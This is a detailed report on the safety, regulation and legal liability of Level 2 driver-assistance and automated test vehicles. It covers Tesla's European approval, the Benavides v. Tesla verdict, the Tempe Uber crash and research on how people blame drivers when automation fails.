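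In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, rates the safeguards on Level 2 systems. Its testers check how accurately the car tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the wheel can defeat the monitoring. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it judged 11 of 14 systems poor and none good.

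The magazine *Consumer Reports* also rates these systems, and the two organisations disagree about some cars. Both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals, according to the NTSB. Neither tests whether adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary car, which Euro NCAP has tested since 2024, so a good rating for monitoring may be a poor guide to how often the driver will have to step in.

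### Does monitoring change behaviour?

Alerts get drivers to look up or touch the wheel, but the evidence that alerts keep drivers engaged is weaker. The NTSB cites a study by Mueller and others in which drivers used a system that required their hands on the wheel. On average, they got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. There should have been fewer warnings if drivers had learned from them to keep hold of the wheel.

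Watching the road may not be enough either. In a test-track experiment by Victor and others, published in 2018, reminders kept participants' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 still drove into a stationary car or a large bag while looking at it. An eye-tracking camera would have classified them as attentive until impact. Many of them had expected their own car to avoid the collision.

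A system can instead leave the driver with some of the steering. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura in which shared steering kept the car in its lane less precisely but kept the driver more involved. Reagan and others found that drivers did more things unrelated to driving when they used a newer generation of one manufacturer's system, which steered for longer without interruption. Smoother automation may therefore need stricter monitoring. Shared steering requires hands on the wheel, so it cannot help with a hands-free system.

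### The European dispute over Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving Supervised after 18 months of tests, Sterling, Roy and Meijer (2026) reported for Reuters. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system. It handles most driving on motorways and city streets, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel if they stay attentive, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). RDW said that proper use of the system "makes a positive contribution to road safety".

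RDW notes that BMW and Ford already had European approvals for hands-free driving on motorways. City streets are harder, because when a child steps off the kerb, the driver may have only a second or two to notice that the car is not braking and to brake. The European Transport Safety Council objected within a week, telling RDW in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appeared to go further than even the forthcoming amendments to Regulation 171 would allow.

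The evidence behind the approval is also in dispute. In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW denied that the data were misleading, and its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that it analysed data from cars driven in Europe and collected its own. Outsiders cannot easily check this because RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

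RDW says that the US and European versions are not comparable. If so, Tesla's American statistics and failures are both weak evidence about whether the European version is safe. The reported failures include drivers asleep at the wheel. A US congressman asked the federal regulator whether Tesla's monitoring works after videos showed 43 such drivers (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The videos show that monitoring can fail but not how often, because they don't include the drivers whom it woke.

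Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas in the United States that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025 with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit them from behind, killing both Tesla drivers. Tesla blacked out its account of each crash in the reports it filed with the regulator, so the public cannot tell whether the cars stopped because their drivers had not responded to alerts.

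In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to change how far the European version may exceed the speed limit. The new margin is 10%, down from 50% (Afonso 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the maximum falls from 75 km/h to 55. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², that shortens the stopping distance from about 62 metres to 40.

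The Dutch approval is provisional, and extending it across the EU requires a vote by the member states. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says this could happen on 15 December. Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

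## How civil courts divide fault between driver and manufacturer

A person hurt in a crash can sue the driver, the company that built the car, or both. Suits over Tesla's driver assistance often end in dismissal or settlement (Fortune, 2025), so few juries have divided fault between an inattentive driver and the design of a Level 2 system. A federal jury in Miami did so in August 2025 in Benavides v. Tesla, assigning 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, which owes $243 million unless its appeal succeeds.

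### The Key Largo crash

After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was steering his Tesla Model S. McGee was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car passed a stop sign at a T-junction at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

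Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on this kind of road. McGee was pressing the accelerator to go faster, so the car kept steering but its cruise control would not brake. He may not have realised that he had taken over the braking.

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out what the car recorded and what the two sides agreed on. The distances below are based on a steady speed of 62 mph.

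| Time before impact | Distance from impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 66 seconds | 1.8 km | A dashboard message says that the cruise control will not brake |
| At least 11 seconds | At least 305 m | The junction is in clear view, as McGee later acknowledged |
| 5.8 seconds | 160 m | The Tahoe comes within the collision warning's stated maximum range |
| 1.65 seconds | 46 m | Autopilot switches off, with a visual alert |

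A driver watching the road would have had ample time to stop, since a car braking hard at 7 m/s² stops from 62 mph in about 55 metres. After McGee bent down, the only alert came too late for anyone to stop. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake.

An alarm at 160 metres would have left McGee nearly four seconds to sit up and start braking. In the pooled takeover experiments, drivers holding a device needed an estimated 2.7 seconds on average. However, the car probably could not have recognised a vehicle parked side-on at night from the edge of its range.

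### Negligence and design defect

McGee's negligence was hardly in dispute. He told the emergency operator that he had not been looking, and he later testified that watching for stop signs was his job, not the car's. He settled with the victims separately, so only Tesla was on trial, but the jury still had to decide his share of the fault.

The plaintiffs could use either of two tests in Florida law to show that the car's design was defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiffs must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Foreseeable misuse, such as a driver dropping a phone, therefore does not automatically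 excuse the manufacturer. But a manufacturer does not have to make a product foolproof or choose the safest possible design.

The plaintiffs said the Model S lacked three safeguards. Tesla's answers below come from the order, Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict (2025), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports the company.

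| Missing safeguard | Plaintiffs' argument | Answer from Tesla and its supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which restricts a system to suitable roads | Cadillac's Super Cruise already had it, and the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017 | SAE guidance left the choice of road to the driver at Level 2 |
| Better driver monitoring | Autopilot let inattentive drivers carry on | Camera monitoring was not industry custom in 2019 |
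| Braking for hazards outside the lane | The car detected the Tahoe and did nothing | No 2019 car could have done this, and braking for false alarms can cause rear-end collisions |

Florida courts judge a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product. This standard helps Tesla most with the third safeguard and least with the first, since a competitor was already selling a geofenced system. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them turn it on along a county road with a stop sign at the end.

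The monitoring claim rests on McGee's history with Autopilot, which locked a driver out after repeated inattention. The parties called this a strikeout, and McGee had 23 in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last drive he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. This record counts against both McGee, who ignored many warnings, and Tesla, whose data showed him ignoring them and whose lockout took only moments to reset.

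Judge Beth Bloom threw out a separate manufacturing-defect claim before the trial because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from the others Tesla had built to the same design.

### Failure to warn

Tesla devoted several pages of its manual to warnings about Autopilot. It told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and said that relying on the cruise control to avoid a collision could lead to serious injury or death. A company does not have to warn people about an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that every licensed driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road.

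Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead that of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision. She found that a jury could reasonably decide either way on whether people would know of that danger. McGee accepted that he was responsible for the car, but he thought of Autopilot as a copilot and expected it to avoid crashes.

The car's screen displayed messages instructing McGee to hold the wheel and be ready to take over. The messages did not mention injury or death, so Bloom treated them as instructions instead of warnings. McGee had never read the manual. In Florida, that would normally defeat the claim, since better wording would not have reached him, but an exception applies if the way the manufacturer presented a warning is why the driver did not read it. The plaintiffs argued that the manual, which drivers read on the touchscreen, was hard to access, and Bloom left that question to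 the jury.

This seems the weaker part of the case against Tesla. McGee owned the car for three months and knew that it had a manual.

### Was the driver the sole cause?

The plaintiffs also had to prove that a defect more likely than not caused their injuries. They had to show both that the injuries would not have happened without the defect and that the defect was a substantial factor in causing them.

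Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark, using a phone, and holding down the accelerator as he went through a stop sign. Tesla says tests showed that even the most advanced 2019 cars could not have avoided a crash at his speed. The plaintiffs' experts agreed that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

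Tesla also argues more broadly that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless people while protecting many others. If a company that adds one such feature becomes liable for not adding several more, Tesla says, it may decide to add none.

The plaintiffs reply that McGee's inattention was a foreseeable result of the design. They argue that Tesla sold a system that steered well enough to make people stop watching, named it Autopilot after the systems that fly planes, and let it run on roads it was not designed for. The NTSB had warned carmakers about both the roads and driver monitoring two years before the crash. On this view, McGee bent down for his phone because he believed the car would cope. Condon (2025), in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, reports McGee's similar testimony that he "trusted the technology too much."

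Bloom refused to rule that McGee was the only cause, because an injury can have several legal causes as long as each is substantial. Her ruling is consistent with the research on complacency, but experiments on groups cannot establish what McGee would have done that evening with Autopilot off. The plaintiffs' best answer is probably that a driver who has to steer is less likely to bend down below the dashboard at 62 mph.

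Pressing the accelerator is less decisive than it sounds, because both sides agreed that McGee never pressed it more than 20% of the way and that Autopilot stays on at that level. They disagreed about whether pressing it had also disabled emergency braking.

### From percentages to dollars

The jury decided the victims' full losses and then each party's share of the fault. Insurance Journal gives Tesla's part of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Dividing by 0.33 gives the full amounts:

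| | Full compensation | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

Each percentage point of fault was therefore worth $1.29 million, and McGee's 67% comes to about $86.4 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so the victims cannot collect McGee's share from Tesla and are left with whatever he paid toward it in his settlement.

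Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant, so the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* did not scale them by Tesla's share of the fault. It added $200 million, bringing the total to $242.57 million, the figure CarComplaints reports. According to Condon, Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million before the trial.

### The appeal

Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In a case about a defective car, that means a disregard for human life comparable to manslaughter. Bolado (2025) reports in *Tesla To Face Punitive Damages Claim At Trial Over Fla. Crash* that Judge Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because there was enough evidence that Tesla knew of Autopilot's dangers.

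In February 2026 she refused to order a new trial or overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Florida, and several business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, addresses only the punitive damages. It argues that a company should not be punished if it followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risks, and was less to blame than someone else. It relies on Tesla v. Banner, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. This may be Tesla's strongest argument, because the federal courts must apply Florida law in this case. However, following industry standards is a poor defence if the whole industry has misjudged how people behave.

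Tesla and its supporters also say that the award is too large. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, and Tesla argues that the US Constitution limits them here to the same amount as the compensation. The possible results differ widely:

| Result of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
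| Cap of three times compensation | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages equal to compensation | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The court could also order a new trial. Tesla says the jury heard prejudicial evidence about other crashes, its handling of data, and statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. It separately wants total compensation cut from $129 million to at most $69 million, which would reduce its share to about $23 million.

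### Trials that Tesla won

Juries had sided with Tesla before. In April 2023 one in Los Angeles rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street while Autopilot was on. The first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot took place later that year. The driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School. Tesla settled another fatal case just before trial. The driver, Huang, had been playing a game on his phone when the car hit a concrete barrier.

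Benavides differed from suits brought by drivers because the plaintiffs had not been in the car. A driver who sues over their own injuries asks a jury to compensate someone who was supposed to be watching the road. Benavides and Angulo were standing at the roadside, so the jury could find McGee mostly at fault and still award damages. The evidence also differed, so one verdict does not establish that bystanders will usually win.

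### Advertising as evidence

In 2016 Tesla released a film of a car driving on Autopilot that opened with the text "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Tesla had staged parts of the film, and one car crashed during production. Musk said that year that Autopilot was already safer than a human driver. Two days before the Key Largo crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. Meanwhile, Tesla told owners in the manual to keep their hands on the wheel at all times.

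It was not established that McGee had seen the film, and he said Musk's claims had not influenced his purchase, though he thought he had watched videos of people driving Teslas hands-free. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida did not need proof that he had believed any particular advertisement, because whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable person would think, and a company's public claims help shape that.

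Bloom dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and Benavides and Angulo had not.

It is hard to say how many people such advertising misleads. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself, a small share that would still amount to many people if it held across all owners.

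Buyers who sue over the advertising itself face a similar problem of proof. Tesla argued that there was no evidence that every member of one group of buyers had seen the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that in October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, ruled that the case could not go ahead as a class action. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

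Tesla's more recent advertising raises the same issue. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company posted a video of a 93-year-old woman using its Full Self-Driving Supervised system to visit family and run errands. In an earlier post, Tesla said that the system "can give you back your freedom", but it says on its support page that the system still needs an attentive driver. Lawyers who represent crash victims, and so have an interest in such claims, told Osmonbekov that people with slow reactions or poor eyesight are badly placed to supervise a car. Their point is sound. Many older people could supervise the system well, but those with the most to gain from it may be unable to.

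### The Katy crash

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the front wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver, Michael Butler, told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was on. Avila's family sued him and Tesla within a week, alleging that the driver assistance was defective, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*.

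Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB then found Butler had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. That one reading from the car shifted much of the apparent blame from the software to the driver. It is also consistent with what Butler said, since a system can be on when a driver overrides it.

A pedal reading does not show why a driver pressed the accelerator. Butler may have mistaken it for the brake, as drivers of ordinary cars sometimes do, or he may have been reacting to something the car did. The family could still argue that the car should have cut its power with a wall ahead, but that would be a different case from one claiming that the software drove the car into a house. Tesla's 2019 Model S manual describes a feature that reduces acceleration when the car detects an object in its path, but warns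 that it may not prevent a collision.

### Who holds the data

Most new American cars have an event data recorder, which keeps a few seconds of speed, accelerator and brake readings from before a crash. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, these readings belong to the car's owner or lessee. They do not show what a Level 2 system detected or why it failed to brake. A Tesla stores that evidence in its computer and, if the car has uploaded it, on the company's servers. A bystander such as Angulo owns none of this data and has to obtain it through the court.

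The plaintiffs in Benavides accused Tesla of hiding or losing video and data that later helped them reconstruct the last moments before the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not deliberately withheld anything. According to Tesla, Judge Bloom found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. The evidence that the car had detected the Tahoe was central to their argument, and without the data they would have had little more than the driver McGee's account of what the car did.

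The public sees much less. Manufacturers have to report serious crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The published reports include the model, the date and the severity of any injuries. But a company can ask NHTSA to withhold some of the details that the Benavides jury needed most: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the system was designed for the conditions the car was in.

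In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more deaths in these reports and questioned how much anyone can learn from the redacted versions (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). As the Katy case illustrates, a report that a system was on is not evidence that it caused the crash. NHTSA can demand more information than it publishes. It is investigating Teslas that ran red lights, and Osmonbekov reports that the agency will consider whether drivers had "prior warning or adequate time" to respond.

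### The EU product liability directive

The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, gives injured people more help with evidence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Cars already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product. If a manufacturer controls a car's updates, it can be liable for a defect in an update released months after the sale, or for failing to supply an update that the car needs to stay safe. Courts judge a product by the safety that people are entitled to expect, considering how the company presents it and how people will foreseeably use it. According to the preamble, warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, so a manual like Tesla's would be a weaker defence.

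A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
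- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can have the court presume it.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In a case like Katy, it could probably do so with the accelerator reading that the NTSB found.

Unlike Florida law, the directive also does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party, such as the driver, helped cause the harm. If a European court found the car defective in a crash like the one in Key Largo, Angulo could recover all of his compensation from the manufacturer instead of 33%. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law. His compensation would probably be much less than $70 million, because European courts tend to award less for injuries, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages. Many victims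 would claim first from the driver's compulsory insurance, and the insurer could then claim against the manufacturer.

When drivers sue over their own injuries, a court can reduce or deny their compensation if they were partly at fault for the crash. To judge that fault, the court would have to decide how much attention a person could fairly be expected to give a car that was steering itself.

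## Criminal charges against drivers and safety operators

The civil jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to the company. A criminal court can only convict or acquit each defendant, and a driver who helped cause a death can be guilty even if the car's design also contributed. In each of the four American cases below, prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat, not the company.

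### What prosecutors must prove

The names of the offences vary by state, but charges over a fatal crash mostly depend on proving recklessness or gross negligence. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. A grossly negligent driver may not notice the risk, but it is so obvious that missing it falls far below ordinary care. Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, while negligent homicide in Arizona requires only criminal negligence, which is close to gross negligence. Prosecutors must also prove that the driver's conduct caused the death.

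A driver could argue that having a Level 2 system engaged undermines the prosecution's case on state of mind. A driver who sincerely believed the car would stop did not knowingly risk a collision, which is a reasonable answer to a charge of recklessness. It is a weaker answer to gross negligence, because the belief may be grossly unreasonable when the manual and dashboard both carry warnings to watch the road. Alerts can also help the prosecution, because a driver who has just dismissed one can hardly deny knowing that the car needed supervision.

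The other possible defence is that the software caused the death. But a Level 2 driver has a duty to watch and brake, so failing to do either can also be a cause. Juries have had little chance to consider these arguments. The two completed cases below ended in plea agreements or pleas of no contest, so no jury decided whether relying on the car was reasonable.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

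On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with an experimental automated driving system. Uber intended the system to reach Level 4, but the company still relied on the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was doing about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected Herzberg.

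| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 seconds | New classification: unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 seconds | New classification: vehicle, not moving |
| 3.9 seconds | Still a vehicle, now predicted to travel along the next lane |
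| 3.8 to 2.7 seconds | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 seconds | New classification: bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 seconds | Still a bicycle, now predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 seconds | New classification: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 seconds | New classification: bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
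| About 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez turns the wheel; the car is doing 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| 0.7 seconds after impact | Vasquez brakes |

The radar detected Herzberg at about 107 metres, nearly four times the distance the car needed to stop with firm braking, but the software had trouble predicting where she would go. It based its predictions on an object's past positions and on an assumed goal, such as continuing along a lane. Every time it changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new, stationary object. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect such crossings.

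Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or applying the brakes very abruptly, the software held off braking for that second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no alert during the delay. Afterwards, the car braked hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

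Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h, assuming the brakes reached full force instantly. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so the reduction would have been smaller.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with that braking on and the sensors working perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

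### What the NTSB found about Vasquez and Uber

Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened. Her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the test system's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction. Her phone was out of view of the camera inside the car, so the finding that it distracted her rests on the direction of her gaze and the streaming records.

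The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and an operator who first saw Herzberg then would have had 1.9 seconds to begin full braking. Counting from the first radar detection, the operator would have had 3.5 seconds.

Even an attentive operator would have had little time to react. Drivers in the pooled takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average, usually after an alert, and Vasquez got no alert until it was too late to help. An attentive operator would also have had to realise that the car was not going to brake, and Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. However, operators were supposed to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which should have made them faster than most drivers in those experiments.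 Even late braking might have given Herzberg time to get clear, because the car hit her with the side of its front end that she was walking towards.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

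Uber's testing division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. It banned operators from using phones, and in less than a year it had caught 18 of them breaking the rule and dismissed nine, so it knew that some operators were doing what Vasquez did. The cars had cameras, but supervisors rarely checked the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

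About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the number of people in each car from two to one to run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). A second person could have noticed Herzberg or made it harder for Vasquez to watch a show. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, the kind of uneventful experience that leads to complacency. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", though it also described the 26.5-second glance as deliberate.

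### The outcome for Vasquez and Uber

In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. That office had taken over the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. The question of charging Vasquez went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

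She pleaded guilty to endangerment instead on 28 July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2023). According to ABC15, the plea agreement would reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It requires a more blameworthy state of mind than negligent homicide but doesn't require proof that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore spared both sides a trial over whether Vasquez could have saved Herzberg in the two or three seconds available and how much Uber's design had contributed to her death.

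### Drivers charged after Level 2 crashes

Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine service driver, appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system. On 29 December 2019, his Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph (119 km/h) and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that no one had applied the brakes, according to *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision* (The Truth About Cars).

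Aziz Riad first pleaded not guilty to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, then changed his plea to no contest. He could have received more than seven years in prison but was sentenced to two years of probation, with up to four years in prison if he violated it, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla driver sentenced to probation for deadly Autopilot crash*. The sentence also included 90 days of house arrest and a programme of visits to a hospital or morgue.

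Experts saw the charges against Aziz Riad as a warning that drivers could not rely on systems like Autopilot to control the car, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023). But six months after he was sentenced, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to fix a defective system meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot (Fortune, 2023). The recall shows that the safeguard against his kind of inattention was inadequate, though not that better alerts would have made him brake.

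Philadelphia prosecutors charged Dimple Patel, the driver whose Mach-E hit two stationary cars while in BlueCruise mode. The charges included homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, involuntary manslaughter and tampering with evidence, according to NBC Philadelphia (2024). FOX 29's *Dimple Patel, woman accused of driving drunk in hands-free mode, killing 2* reports that a court later allowed all the charges except tampering to proceed.

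Patel's lawyer argued that Pennsylvania law requires a court to find a causal link between the driver's intoxication and the deaths, according to the Associated Press' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E* (2024). A defendant in this position could argue that a sober driver trusting BlueCruise would also have hit the cars. The evidence on this point is mixed. The NTSB found that a driver just ahead of Patel swerved around the same cars, so they were avoidable, but that driver then lost control and hit the barriers. Patel was also speeding, and a sober driver might not have been.

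In the newest case, prosecutors charged the driver Michael Butler with manslaughter within two weeks of a June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, that killed Martha Avila in her home. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), Butler told police that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, and that he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". According to an arrest affidavit, the car was traveling at up to 73 mph (117 km/h), more than twice the limit, with no braking in the last minute. Tests found no alcohol or common street drugs.

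If Butler did lose consciousness without warning, the blackout may matter more to his defence than the automation. He could not have knowingly taken a risk while unconscious, so prosecutors would need to show that he had been reckless before he blacked out. He denied having felt ill, and the accelerator reading does not establish whether he was conscious. Saying that Full Self-Driving was on helps him less, because the system also requires an attentive driver.

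### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the operator takes the blame. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447.

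The Tempe case fits her description in several ways. Uber disabled one emergency braking system, restricted another, and relied on a lone operator to make up for both. The operator was the only person charged. Different engineers and managers made the decisions that raised the risk of a crash, and a company is usually hard to convict unless prosecutors can show that someone senior enough to represent it had the required state of mind.

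The usual reply is that these operators knowingly neglected a duty. Vasquez may have been prone to complacency, but she still chose to stream a television show. Patel's alleged choice to drive after drinking had even less to do with automation. Both women could have taken control of their cars at any time, but they weren't paying attention, and they were at least partly responsible for that.

This is a good argument for holding the operators responsible, but it does not explain why the company should escape responsibility. Elish argues that the human gets too much blame and the organisation too little. Vasquez's conduct is strong evidence against the first claim in her case, but it hardly affects the second. Uber knew that operators used phones, had cameras that could catch them, and seldom checked the footage.

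None of the four prosecutions tests the first claim very well, because none clearly involves a driver who was sober and attentive but still failed to take over in time. Victor and others observed such failures in a test-track experiment, where some participants hit an obstacle while looking straight at it. Convicting a driver like that of a serious crime would be much closer to what Elish describes. Prosecutors may be less inclined to bring such a case, and a phone record or a blood test makes cases involving distraction or intoxication far easier to prove.

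### Whom people blame when both err

Experiments give some support to Elish's view of how people assign blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and the researchers varied whether each was a human or a machine. In a Level 2 car, the machine is the main driver and the human is the second.

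In some of the stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly intervened, so only the second driver made a mistake. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both made mistakes. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, as happened in the Tempe crash, participants blamed the machine less.

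*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers et al., 2022) examined whether people make allowances for automation's effects on drivers. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver rather than the vehicle or its manufacturer. This is troubling because it suggests that explaining these effects to a jury might not change its verdict much.

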